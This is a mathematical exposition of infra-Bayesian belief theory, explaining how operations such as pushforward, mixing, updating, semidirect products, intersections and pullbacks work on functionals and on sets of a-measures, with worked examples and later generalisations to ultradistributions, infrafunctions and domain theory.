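The last functional has none of the properties in the dictionary. Since h(1) = 1 but h(2) = 1.5, it is neither homogeneous nor C-additive. A cohomogeneous functional with h(0) = 0 must have h(−1) = −1, but here h(0) = 0 and h(−1) = −2. These two values also rule out a Lipschitz constant of 1. The minimal point (2, 0) meets the condition for homogeneity and (0.5, 0.5) meets the condition for cohomogeneity, but each property requires all the minimal points to meet its condition.

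## Operations on beliefs: when functionals shorten a proof and when sets do

An agent has to average hypotheses, map beliefs from one space of outcomes to another, update them on evidence and combine them. Kosoy and Appel usually define such an operation on functionals first, because the formula from ordinary probability theory often still makes sense when h replaces the expected value. They then guess the matching operation on pairs (m, b) and check that the infimum over the resulting set gives the new functional. If it does, the canonical set is the upper completion of that set's closed convex hull.

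### Mixing and pushing forward

Let T be a continuous map from X to Y. A belief h about the outcome x induces a belief about T(x), which assigns the value h(f∘T) to a payoff function f on Y. Kosoy and Appel call this belief the pushforward of h. In the set form, we move the weight of each measure m along T and leave b unchanged. The integral of f under the moved measure is m(f∘T), so the two forms have the same expectations.

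A mixture with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1 gives f the value w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + …. Its set consists of all the averages, with the same weights, of one pair from each Hᵢ. For example, suppose we give equal weight to the belief that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the belief that it is between 0.6 and 1. The averages of one number from each interval run from 0.4 to 0.7, so this mixture is the coin belief from the first section.

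Mixing before pushing forward gives the same result as mixing afterwards. If h is the mixture, then

(pushforward of h)(f) = h(f∘T) = w₁·h₁(f∘T) + w₂·h₂(f∘T) + …

= w₁·(pushforward of h₁)(f) + w₂·(pushforward of h₂)(f) + ….

The same proof on sets is much longer in the August 2020 version, where upper completion adds sa-measures. A member of the pushforward of Hᵢ is then a moved pair plus an sa-measure on Y. The proof must show that every average of such sums is a moved average plus an sa-measure, and the converse. With infinitely many hypotheses, it must also show that the averages of the pairs and of the sa-measures converge separately, given only that the averages of their sums converge. Both converge because the constant payoff ½ bounds the size of every sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel call the set-level proof quite nontrivial, since it would also involve checking each condition in the definition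 of an infradistribution.

In the revised theory, the moved set needs no completion. Raising b has the same effect before and after the move, and a limit of moved pairs is itself a moved pair because the measures in H lie in a compact set.

An infinite mixture qualifies in the revised theory only if w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … is finite, where wᵢ is the weight on Hᵢ and Lᵢ is the largest mass of any measure in Hᵢ. This condition also gives the mixture compact almost-support. For any ε > 0, there is an n such that the terms after the n-th add up to less than ε/2. For each of H₁, …, Hₙ, there is a compact set outside which every measure in Hᵢ has mass at most ε/2. The union of these n sets is compact, and every averaged measure has mass at most ε outside it.

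### Updating in both forms

Suppose an observation has probability L(x) if the outcome is x, where L is continuous, and let u(x) be the payoff at x if the observation does not occur. Kosoy and Appel call u the off-event utility. An agent that will receive f after the observation faces the overall payoff

f_L = L·f + (1 − L)·u.

If L takes only the values 0 and 1, the observation rules out some outcomes. The general case reduces to this one if each outcome also includes whether the observation occurred.

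The updated functional takes the value of the overall payoff and restores the normalisation:

(h updated)(f) = (h(f_L) − h(0_L)) / P, where P = h(1_L) − h(0_L).

Here 0_L and 1_L are the overall payoffs for f = 0 and f = 1. If h is the expected value under a single distribution μ, the terms containing u cancel and the formula becomes μ(L·f)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For other beliefs, u can affect how the agent ranks payoffs after the observation.

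On sets, the update sends each pair (m, b) to

(L·m, b + m((1 − L)·u) − h(0_L)) / P,

where L·m is the measure m with the weight at each x multiplied by L(x). Before the subtraction and division, the new pair gives f the value m(L·f) + m((1 − L)·u) + b, which equals m(f_L) + b. Its infimum over H is h(f_L), so the two forms agree.

### A worked update

Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent's set is the segment between the distributions A = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with b = 0. An observation rules out the third outcome. The payoffs are f₁ and f₂ on the first two outcomes and u = ½ on the third. The expected payoff is then 0.2f₁ + 0.2f₂ + 0.3 under A and 0.6f₁ + 0.2f₂ + 0.1 under B.

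For f = 0 these values are 0.3 and 0.1, so h(0_L) = 0.1. For f = 1 they are 0.7 and 0.9, so h(1_L) = 0.7 and P = 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.6 gives

(h updated)(f) = the smaller of (f₁ + f₂ + 1)/3 and f₁ + f₂/3.

The expression from A has weight 1/3 on each remaining outcome and b = 1/3. The expression from B has weights 1 and 1/3, and b = 0. The original belief was crisp, but the updated one is not.

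Other off-event utilities give different beliefs:

| u | P | Updated value, from A and from B | Extreme minimal points (λ, b) | Worst case for payoffs in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Smaller of (f₁ + f₂)/2 and (3f₁ + f₂)/2 | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | A |
| ½ | 0.6 | Smaller of (f₁ + f₂ + 1)/3 and f₁ + f₂/3 | (2/3, 1/3) and (4/3, 0) | A if f₁ > ½, B if f₁ < ½ |
| 1 | 0.8 | Smaller of (f₁ + f₂ + 2)/4 and (3f₁ + f₂)/4 | (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) | B |

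Before normalisation, the value under A minus the value under B is 0.4·(u − f₁), so A is the worst case when f₁ is above u, and B is the worst case when f₁ is below u. The payoff f₂ does not affect this comparison because A and B give outcome 2 the same probability. The rows for 0 and 1 illustrate that updating with u = 0 keeps a belief homogeneous and updating with u = 1 keeps it cohomogeneous.

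For payoffs between 0 and 1, the update with u = 0 therefore gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior of A, (½, ½), although A gave the observation a probability of only 0.4. The update with u = 1 gives the posterior of B, (¾, ¼), and B gave the observation a probability of 0.8. Kosoy and Appel find u = 1 more sensible for an agent that does not care about the ruled-out outcomes, because it tends to favour distributions that gave the observation a high probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum likelihood rule also selects B here.

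This is only a tendency, and it can fail if A is replaced with (0, 0.7, 0.3), which gives the observation a probability of 0.7. If the payoff is 1 on outcome 1 and 0 on outcome 2, then with u = 1 the overall payoff has expected value 0.3 under the new distribution and 0.8 under B. The new distribution is therefore the worst case, even though it makes the observation less likely than B does.

### Why the update keeps to the plan

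Suppose u = ½ and the agent chooses between two payoffs before the observation. The first is 0.8 on outcome 1 and 0 on outcome 2, and the second is 0.42 on both. Their overall values are 0.46 and 0.436, so the agent plans to take the first. After the update their values are 0.6 and 0.56, and the agent keeps to its plan. Updating A and B separately by Bayes' rule would give 0.4 and 0.42, and the agent would switch to the second.

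The general reason is easy to see in functional form. The updated value of f is the earlier value of f_L minus a constant, divided by a positive constant, so both values rank the payoffs in the same order.

The same observation gives a short proof about repeated updates. Suppose the agent updates on L and then on L′, with the same u both times. The overall payoff is

L·(L′·f + (1 − L′)·u) + (1 − L)·u = LL′·f + (1 − LL′)·u,

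which is the overall payoff for a single update on LL′. The two procedures can differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. Both results give 0 the value 0 and 1 the value 1, so they are equal. On sets, one would have to track how each rescaling changes every mass and every constant term.

### A Bayes rule for mixtures

Theorem 6 of the August 2020 version describes how a mixture of hypotheses h₁, h₂, … changes after an observation. Let Pᵢ be the value of P for hᵢ. Rearranging the update formula gives

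hᵢ(f_L) − hᵢ(0_L) = Pᵢ·(hᵢ updated)(f).

The weighted average of the left-hand sides is the numerator in the mixture's update, and the weighted average of the Pᵢ is its denominator. Therefore

(mixture updated)(f) = Σ wᵢPᵢ·(hᵢ updated)(f) / Σ wᵢPᵢ.

The agent can update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by Pᵢ. For an ordinary distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of the observation, and the theorem becomes Bayes' rule. If A and B above are two hypotheses with equal weights, their new weights are 1/3 and 2/3. For other beliefs, Pᵢ is the difference in value, under the hypothesis, between receiving 1 and receiving 0 after the observation, so it measures how much is at stake there.

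If Pᵢ = 0, we cannot renormalise hᵢ. For payoffs between 0 and 1, hᵢ(f_L) is then constant, so the hypothesis drops out, provided some other Pᵢ is positive.

With negative payoffs, dropping a hypothesis whose P is 0 can give a wrong answer. For example, an agent might give equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin, one certain of heads and the other the sharp belief that either side could come up. The coin lands heads, and u = 0. Under the sharp belief, a payoff t on heads has the overall value min(t, 0), so its P is 0. The mixture's updated value is t + min(t, 0), which is t for positive t but 2t for negative t. Discarding the sharp belief would give t in both cases. In the revised theory, the agent should therefore average the differences hᵢ(f_L) − hᵢ(0_L) first, then divide once.

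The weights may themselves be uncertain. *LBIT Proofs 6*, from the proofs Appel published with the December 2020 revision, derives a rule for an agent with a crisp belief about which hypothesis is true. If ζ is the functional of that belief, the updated value of f is

(ζ(Pᵢ·(hᵢ updated)(f) + hᵢ(0_L)) − ζ(hᵢ(0_L))) / (ζ(hᵢ(1_L)) − ζ(hᵢ(0_L))),

where ζ treats the expression in i as a payoff that depends on the hypothesis. The term hᵢ(0_L) no longer cancels, because the weights that are worst for f may not be the worst for 0.

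The worked update is an example of this rule with two hypotheses, A and B, where ζ takes the smaller of their two values. With u = ½, the terms hᵢ(0_L) are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The numerator subtracts the smaller term, 0.1, from both, so A still has b = 1/3 after the division.

### Beliefs in two stages

Often one outcome affects what the agent believes about the next. Suppose that x comes first and that the agent then has the belief K(x) about an outcome y. Kosoy and Appel call the joint belief the semidirect product of h and K:

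(joint belief)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

The inner functional gives the worst-case value of f for each x, and h then evaluates the result as a payoff that depends on x. Let x be the outcome of flipping the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. After heads, the agent flips a second coin whose chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.5, and after tails it flips a fair one. A ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads is worth 0.2 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Before the first flip, it is worth the smaller of 0.4·0.2 + 0.6·0.5 and 0.7·0.2 + 0.3·0.5, which is 0.29.

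Even if K(x) is the same for every x, the order of the stages can matter. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if a fair coin matches a coin about which the agent knows nothing. If the fair coin comes first, the unknown coin's distribution may depend on the result, so in the worst case the coins never match and the ticket is worth 0. If the unknown coin comes first, the fair coin matches it half the time, so the ticket is worth 0.5.

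The formula takes one line, but h accepts only bounded continuous payoffs. *LBIT Proofs 3* (2020) therefore begins by showing that the inner values form such a payoff. Kosoy and Appel require three things of K:

- The Lipschitz constants of all the K(x) have a common bound M.
- If xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(g) converges to K(x)(g) for every fixed payoff g on Y.
- For every ε > 0 and every compact set of values of x, one compact subset of Y is an ε-almost-support for all the corresponding K(x).

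Let xₙ converge to x. The points xₙ and x form a compact set, so one compact set C in Y is an ε-almost-support for all the beliefs K(xₙ) and K(x). The function f is uniformly continuous on the product of these two compact sets, so for large n the payoffs f(xₙ, ·) and f(x, ·) differ by at most ε on C. If |f| is at most R, they differ by at most 2R elsewhere. By the inequality for almost-supports, the values of the two payoffs under K(xₙ) differ by at most Mε + 2Rε. The value of the fixed payoff f(x, ·) under K(xₙ) converges to its value under K(x), so the inner function is continuous. It is also bounded by MR.

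The set form uses a pair (m, b) from H and, for every x, a pair (nₓ, cₓ) from the set of K(x). The joint measure spreads the weight that m gives to x over Y according to nₓ, and the new constant is b plus the integral of cₓ under m. Kosoy and Appel treat cₓ as weight on an extra point of Y, much as El Karoui and Ravanelli added default as an extra outcome.

The integrals make sense only if the chosen pair depends measurably on x, and the masses and constants must also be bounded. Showing that the expectations agree requires choosing a nearly worst pair for every x at once, measurably in x. With finitely many values of x, as for the coins, any choice is measurable. In general the proof needs a selection argument, which the functional form avoids because the values of K(x) are already infima over the pairs.

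Functionals also give short proofs about the semidirect product of h and K. If every K(x) is C-additive and f depends only on x, then f(x) is a constant inside K(x), so K(x) returns it unchanged. Projecting the product onto the x coordinate therefore gives back h.

Infinitely many stages take far more work. For C-additive beliefs, *LBIT Proofs 3* truncates a payoff after n stages by assuming the worst continuation within fixed compact sets, evaluates the result stage by stage, and lets n grow. The limit does not depend on the choice of compact sets, but proving that it exists and has the required properties takes ten parts.

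Proving that sharp beliefs combine into a sharp joint belief takes both functionals and sets. If h takes a payoff's minimum over a compact set C, and K(x) takes its minimum over a compact set D(x), the formula gives the minimum of f(x, y) over all x in C and y in D(x). The joint belief is sharp if these points (x, y) form a compact set. Appel shows that they do by using particular payoffs to prove that D(x) varies continuously. For instance, take a payoff that is 1 on D(x) and falls to 0 at distance ε. If D(xₙ) kept containing points at least ε away from D(x) as xₙ → x, K(xₙ) would keep giving this payoff the value 0, whereas K(x) gives it the value 1.

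### Intersections

One belief is at least as informative as another if it gives every payoff at least as high a value. This corresponds to set inclusion, since h′ ≥ h at every payoff exactly when H′ is a subset of H. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy (2021) states a result about projecting beliefs as a chain of two inclusions and derives one of them directly from an earlier result.

The most informative belief below both h₁ and h₂ is their infimum, which takes the smaller of h₁(f) and h₂(f) at each f. The matching set is the convex hull of the union of H₁ and H₂. For the coin intervals from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, that hull is the interval from 0.2 to 1.

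The least informative belief above both is their supremum. Its set is the intersection of H₁ and H₂, because every set contained in both is contained in the intersection. The functional is harder to find, since the larger of two concave functions may not be concave. Kosoy and Appel have to take the concave monotone hull, the lowest concave and monotone functional above both:

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = the supremum of p·h₁(k₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(k₂),

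over all p from 0 to 1 and all payoffs k₁ and k₂ with p·k₁ + (1 − p)·k₂ ≤ f.

Suppose one source tells the agent that the first of three outcomes has probability at least 0.3, and another that the second has probability at least 0.4. A ticket that pays 1 on either of these outcomes and nothing on the third is worth 0.3 under the first belief and 0.4 under the second. Both bounds hold in the intersection, so the ticket is worth 0.7 there. The formula gives this value with p = ½, k₁ = (2, 0, 0) and k₂ = (0, 2, 0), since h₁(k₁) = 0.6 and h₂(k₂) = 0.8, which average to 0.7.

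These payoffs of 2 help explain why Kosoy and Appel gave up the restriction to values between 0 and 1. Under that restriction, the supremum gives the ticket a value of only 0.4, because both of the old upper-complete sets contain the pair with weights (0, 0.1, 0.6) and b = 0.3. In the set for the first source, this pair is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) plus an sa-measure that removes 0.3 from outcome 1 and adds 0.3 to b. In the set for the second source, it is (0, 0.4, 0.6) plus an sa-measure that removes 0.3 from outcome 2 and adds 0.3 to b. The pair is therefore in the intersection, and it gives the ticket the value 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The second source alone gives the same value, so adding the first source provides no further information about this ticket.

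For all bounded payoffs, the set form also makes compact almost-support easy to check. If every measure in H₁ has at most ε of its mass outside a compact set C, so does every measure in the intersection, and C is therefore an ε-almost-support for the supremum. Kosoy and Appel instead work with the functional. They take a compact almost-support for each belief, construct two new payoffs with Michael's selection theorem, and show that the union of the two compact sets is an almost-support for the supremum.

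### When an intersection is not an infradistribution

The intersection of two infradistribution sets is always closed, convex and upper complete, but it may be empty. Suppose one belief puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.2, and the other puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. Let k₁ pay c on tails and −c on heads, and let k₂ be its negative. Then k₁ has value 0.6c under the first belief, and k₂ has value 0.2c under the second. The two payoffs average to 0 and their values average to 0.4c, which grows without bound as c increases, so the formula gives the payoff 0 an infinite value.

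A nonempty intersection can also fail by violating normalisation. On the one-point space, let h₁(t) be the smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2, and let h₂(t) = t. The set for h₂ contains only pairs with m = 1, and h₁ requires b ≥ 1/3 when m = 1. The intersection therefore consists of the pairs (1, b) with b ≥ 1/3, and its functional is t + 1/3. Renormalising would give t, which is below h₁ at t = 1/3, so it is not an upper bound for the two beliefs, nor is any other infradistribution.

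The supremum exists exactly when the intersection contains a pair with b = 0 and a pair with λ + b = 1. An infinite family of beliefs has a supremum if every finite subfamily does. In each set, the pairs with b = 0 form a compact set, and any finite number of these compact sets have a pair in common, so by compactness all of them do. The same argument works for the pairs with λ + b = 1.

This argument depends on the compactness condition in the revised theory. For each n, the set of all distributions on the natural numbers from n upwards fails this condition. Any finite number of these sets have a distribution in common, but no distribution belongs to all of them.

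### Preimages

A pullback reverses a pushforward. Given a map T from X to Y and a belief h about T(x), it is the least informative belief about x whose pushforward is h. Its set is a preimage: it contains (m, b) exactly when moving m along T gives a pair in H. Its functional is

(pullback of h)(f) = the supremum of h(k) over all payoffs k on Y with k∘T ≤ f.

For example, we can merge outcomes 2 and 3 in the worked update into one outcome, "other". Pushing the original belief forward leaves a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 for outcome 1. Pulling this back gives every distribution on the three outcomes that assigns outcome 1 a probability in this range. The original belief fixed the probability of outcome 2 at 0.2, but merging erases that information, so the value of a ticket on outcome 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.

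Kosoy and Appel require T(X) to be a support for h, since otherwise no belief about x could produce h. They also require T to be proper, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. In set form, properness immediately gives compact almost-support, because if a moved measure has at most ε of its mass outside a compact set C, the original measure has at most ε outside the preimage of C. Their proof with functionals again uses a selection theorem.

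Moving a measure changes neither its total mass λ nor its b, so a pullback preserves every property in the dictionary that depends only on λ and b.

Functionals suit proofs about operations that change the payoff before h evaluates it, such as pushing forward, updating and adding a stage. Mixing only averages the results, so an identity between these operations often reduces to substituting one payoff into another. Sets suit operations that restrict the measures. They also suit proofs that every measure has some property, such as a limit on its mass, because each subset inherits the property. A functional proof of the same fact must construct suitable payoffs, which is why Kosoy and Appel needed selection theorems for suprema and pullbacks. For semidirect products, the set form requires the selection instead.

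## Generalisations and uses of the theorem up to 2026

The proof of LF-duality relies far more on convexity than on taking the worst case, so Kosoy and Appel could replace the worst case with the best case, or swap measures and payoff functions, and keep most of the argument. Extending the theorem to spaces of computations required a new proof.

### Best cases

An ultradistribution gives each payoff function its best-case expectation. Its set consists of pairs (m, b) with b at most 0, and its functional is

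g(f) = the supremum of m(f) + b over the set.

For the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the heads ticket is now worth 0.7 and the tails ticket 0.6. These values sum to 1.3, although the two tickets together pay only 1. A supremum of affine functions is convex, so g is convex instead of concave. Adding a pair with the same m as an existing pair but a lower b never changes the supremum, so lower completion replaces upper completion. The greatest b allowed for m is the infimum of g(f) − m(f) over all payoffs f.

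These sets correspond one to one to the convex, monotone, Lipschitz functionals g with compact almost-support, g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1 (Proposition 38 of the revised theory). *LBIT Proofs 5* repeats the earlier proof with the inequalities reversed, including the mistake of treating every continuous linear functional on C_B(X) as a measure.

A change of sign gives a shorter proof. The functional h(f) = −g(−f) is concave, and its set contains (m, −b) whenever the set for g contains (m, b). The other conditions carry over except the normalisation at 1, since g(1) = 1 becomes h(−1) = −1. This affects only the scale, so the repaired theorem for h gives the theorem for g.

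The difference in scale limits which beliefs have a best-case counterpart. If h(t) = min(2t, (t + 1)/2), then −h(−t) = max(2t, (t − 1)/2), which is 2 at t = 1 and so is not normalised. For a crisp belief, h(−1) = −1, and the same set of distributions gives both the worst-case and best-case functionals, which Walley called the lower and upper previsions.

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel knew of no use for ultradistributions. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* provided one the next year. It scores an agent by its losses, so the worst case is the largest expected value. The beliefs in that theory are homogeneous ultracontributions, which are closed convex sets of measures on a finite space. Each measure has total mass at most 1, and the set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members.

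For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.4) generates the set of all measures with weight at most 0.6 on the first outcome and at most 0.4 on the second. Removing weight cannot raise the expected value of a non-negative f, so including the smaller measures does not change the maximum expected value. These beliefs are not crisp, because their masses vary, but b is always 0 and the space is finite. We can therefore recover the set from its functional using only the separation of a point from a convex set in finitely many dimensions.

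### Worst cases over payoff functions

In the expression m(f) + b, an infradistribution fixes a set of pairs (m, b) and takes f as its input. An infrafunction fixes a set of pairs (f, b) and takes m as its input:

F(m) = the infimum of m(f) + b over the set.

Appel introduced infrafunctions to describe agents that gain by randomising. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* lists several cases where randomising would help, such as exploring an environment, choosing among promising plans, or staying close to the distribution of what a human would do. Ordinary expected value gives no reason to randomise in these cases, because it is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so some single action is always at least as good as any mixture.

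Matching pennies shows how this changes when F is concave. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the agent shows heads with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails. Its worst-case value is

F(q) = the smaller of 2q − 1 and 1 − 2q.

Showing heads for certain has the value −1, and so does showing tails for certain. An even mixture has the value 0.

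Suppose now that we know only F. A payoff function with value u on heads and v on tails belongs to the set if qu + (1 − q)v is at least F(q) for every q. (For probability distributions, any constant b can be included in u and v.) Since F is linear on each side of q = ½, it is enough to check q = 0, ½ and 1, which gives

v ≥ −1, u + v ≥ 0 and u ≥ −1.

The corners of this region are (1, −1), the payoffs against an opponent who shows heads, and (−1, 1), the payoffs against one who shows tails. The segment between them contains the payoffs against every mixed strategy of the opponent, so F determines the game.

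The same construction produces an opponent even when there is none. Suppose an agent simply values being unpredictable, and F(q) is the entropy −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q). This equals the minimum over r of

−q·ln r − (1 − q)·ln(1 − r).

The agent behaves as if a forecaster announced a probability r of heads and then gave the agent a payoff that increased with the forecast's error. For q = 0.8, the minimum expected payoff is about 0.50, at r = 0.8, while a forecast of 0.5 would give 0.69. At q = 1 no forecast attains the infimum, because the payoff on heads approaches 0 only as r approaches 1, and the payoff on tails then grows without limit.

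By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a real-valued F on the probability distributions over a compact space of actions has such a representation exactly when it is concave and upper semicontinuous. Exchanging the roles of measures and payoffs also rules out anything like a Banach limit, because under weak convergence the continuous linear functionals on measures are exactly the bounded continuous payoffs, whether or not X is compact. Appel called most of the proofs routine and the theory highly incomplete.

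A related result, based on an idea of Kosoy's, does need pairs with varying mass and b. A designer who wants a policy to do well in several environments scores its expected utility x in each environment e by an increasing function V(e, x), then judges the policy by its lowest score. If V is concave in x, it is the lower envelope of straight lines ax + b, and each line is the value of an a-measure with mass a and constant b. For instance, the score min(x, (x + 0.5)/2), which rises half as fast once x exceeds 0.5, is the lower of the values given by the environment itself and by a copy with mass 0.5 and b = 0.25.

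Appel extended this to scores that are not concave, provided that the slope of V stays above some c > 0 and its second derivative stays below some C. The proof рescales all the scores by one increasing function that makes them concave, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Appel found this rescaling the hardest part of the proof, but 1 − e^(−kV) with k = C/c² works. Its second derivative in x has the sign of V″ − k(V′)², which is at most C − kc² = 0. For V = (x + x²)/2, where c = ½ and C = 1, this gives k = 4.

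### Appel's correction for Polish spaces

Appel later found the mistake in the proof for non-compact spaces. The example that exposed it is the functional that takes a payoff f on the natural numbers to the limit inferior of f(n), the lowest value that f(n) keeps returning close to as n grows. Like a Banach limit, this functional is concave and monotone, with Lipschitz constant 1, but its corresponding set is empty. The 2020 theorem still holds because it requires compact almost-support, which excludes both functionals.

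Appel's replacement theorem covers concave, monotone functionals h with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and h(0) ≥ 0. Such a functional comes from a set of a-measures exactly when its values converge to h(f) whenever payoffs decrease to f at every outcome, which is the condition Delbaen and Nendel found. Appel's definition instead refers to the greatest lower bound among continuous payoffs, but the decrease has to be to f at every outcome. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the payoffs max(0, 1 − nx) have 0 as their greatest continuous lower bound. The point mass at 0 is a measure, yet it gives each of these payoffs the value 1, so the values do not converge to 0.

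A second theorem shows that a functional is continuous in the topology whose dual consists of measures exactly when it has a weaker form of compact almost-support, in which the compact set may depend on the size of the payoffs. Appel made this continuity part of a new definition, which readmits the relative-entropy functional on the natural numbers but still excludes complete ignorance.

The new definition also admits the functional that is +∞ everywhere, which corresponds to the empty set, so two contradictory beliefs about a coin have an intersection. But the limit on the Lipschitz constant excludes min(2t, (t + 1)/2). Appel offered the 115 pages of proofs on request instead of posting them. No computer-checked proof of LF-duality seems to have appeared by December 2026.

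### Beliefs about computations

Domain theory describes the data types of programming languages as ordered sets, called domains. An element is higher if it contains more information, and a computation that never produces anything is at the bottom. Appel needed infradistributions on domains to express worst-case beliefs about the output of programs.

The smallest useful example has two elements, "runs forever" and, above it, "halts". A payoff function in domain theory must be Scott-continuous, meaning it never falls as information increases and it preserves limits of increasing chains. Here this requires only that the payoff for halting be at least the payoff for running forever, so a function that penalises only halting is not allowed.

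Appel first showed that worst-case expectations extend to Scott-continuous payoffs that are bounded below. On a Polish space, every such payoff is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous payoffs, and their expectations converge to its expectation. If the sequence is not increasing, this convergence can fail even on a compact space. On the interval from 0 to 1, let fₙ be 1 except for a narrow dip to 0 at 1/2ⁿ that gets narrower as n grows. These payoffs converge to 1 at every point, but under complete ignorance each has worst-case expectation 0, not 1.

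On domains, the payoffs do not form a vector space, so the usual Hahn–Banach theorem does not apply and the original proof of LF-duality fails. Payoffs can be added and multiplied by positive numbers, but the negative of a payoff is usually not a payoff. They can also take the value +∞, so the difference h(f) − m(f) in the conjugate formula can be undefined.

In *Hahn-Banach Type Theorems for Locally Convex Cones*, Roth (2000) proved a version of the Hahn-Banach theorem for cones, in which a linear functional fits between a superlinear one and a sublinear one above it, even when infinite values are allowed. According to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, Roth and Klaus Keimel's earlier work on ordered cones may have brought non-Hausdorff topologies into functional analysis for the first time. In such a topology, two distinct points need not have disjoint neighbourhoods. Domains have such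 topologies, since every open set that contains "runs forever" also contains "halts".

Appel adapted Roth's proof to get a theorem for concave and convex functionals. Let X be compact and locally compact, let ψ be concave and Scott-continuous, and let φ be convex with ψ ≤ φ. Then some affine, Scott-continuous functional lies between them. Compactness ensures that every payoff is bounded below. Every domain is compact, because the only open set containing its bottom element is the whole space.

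To derive the duality, let f be a payoff and t a number above ψ(f), and let φ equal t at f and +∞ everywhere else. The affine functional between ψ and φ is given by an a-measure. It is at least ψ for every payoff and at most t at f. Since t can be arbitrarily close to ψ(f), ψ is the infimum of the a-measures above it. Appel states this for domains that have a countable basis and in which every set with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

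This recovers the functional from its set, but it does not characterise the sets, which are larger than on ordinary spaces. Suppose a program has value u if it runs forever and v if it halts. If it halts with probability 0.5, its expected value is u + 0.5·(v − u). A higher chance of halting never lowers this value, so the recovered set contains every halting probability from 0.5 to 1, and the beliefs "exactly 0.5" and "at least 0.5" are represented by the same set.

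### Earlier theorems in computer science

More than a decade before LF-duality, computer scientists matched sets with functionals on such spaces to describe programs that make both random choices and choices with no assigned probabilities. The sets contain valuations, the counterpart of measures in domain theory, and together form a structure called a powercone. The functionals are previsions, which Goubault-Larrecq developed from Walley's. Goubault-Larrecq in 2008 and Keimel and Plotkin in 2009 showed that the model using sets and the model using functionals are isomorphic.

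The more general result is in Goubault-Larrecq (2024), *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)*, which corrects the proof of a lemma in the 2017 version. It uses Keimel's separation theorems for cones and the Schröder–Simpson theorem, which states that every continuous linear functional on valuations is given by integrating a payoff function. Kosoy and Appel's first theorem of August 2020 played the same role in their proof. *Domain-complete and LCS-complete spaces* (2019) extends what appears to be the same isomorphism to a class that includes all Polish spaces. Appel's sandwich theorem does not cover all Polish spaces, since many are not locally compact.

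An isomorphism also identifies the sets, which Appel's corollary leaves out. But previsions scale with the payoff, so these theorems cover only beliefs with b = 0. One can try to include b by adding an outcome with payoff s > 0 and setting

k(f, s) = s·h(f/s).

This functional scales with the payoffs, and b becomes the weight on the new outcome. For h(t) = min(2t, (t + 1)/2), the functional is the smaller of 2t and (t + s)/2. The case s = 0 requires a limit, and one would have to check that k is still Scott-continuous there.

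### Which beliefs later work uses

Kosoy's 2024 work on imprecise bandits uses only crisp beliefs. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the results. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown convex set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set each round. Regret measures how far the learner's reward falls short of the value that the best arm guarantees.

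Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work on robust online decision making extends this to other kinds of decision, including reinforcement learning, and lets the adversary's choices depend on everything that has happened so far. Each decision still has a convex set of probability distributions, and Walley's envelope theorem already matches such sets with functionals, so neither work needs the full strength of LF-duality.

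The recent introductions to the theory also leave out the constant term. Gelb's examples use plain sets of distributions, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers only crisp beliefs. Appel keeps the constant term in more abstract work, but prefers a-measures with λ + b at most 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1. Such an a-measure is an ordinary probability distribution on X with two extra outcomes, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.

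The reinforcement-learning agent of Aryal and colleagues (2026) uses general a-measures because it updates its beliefs. It never has to turn a functional back into a set, so it relies only on the fact that minimal points determine every expectation.
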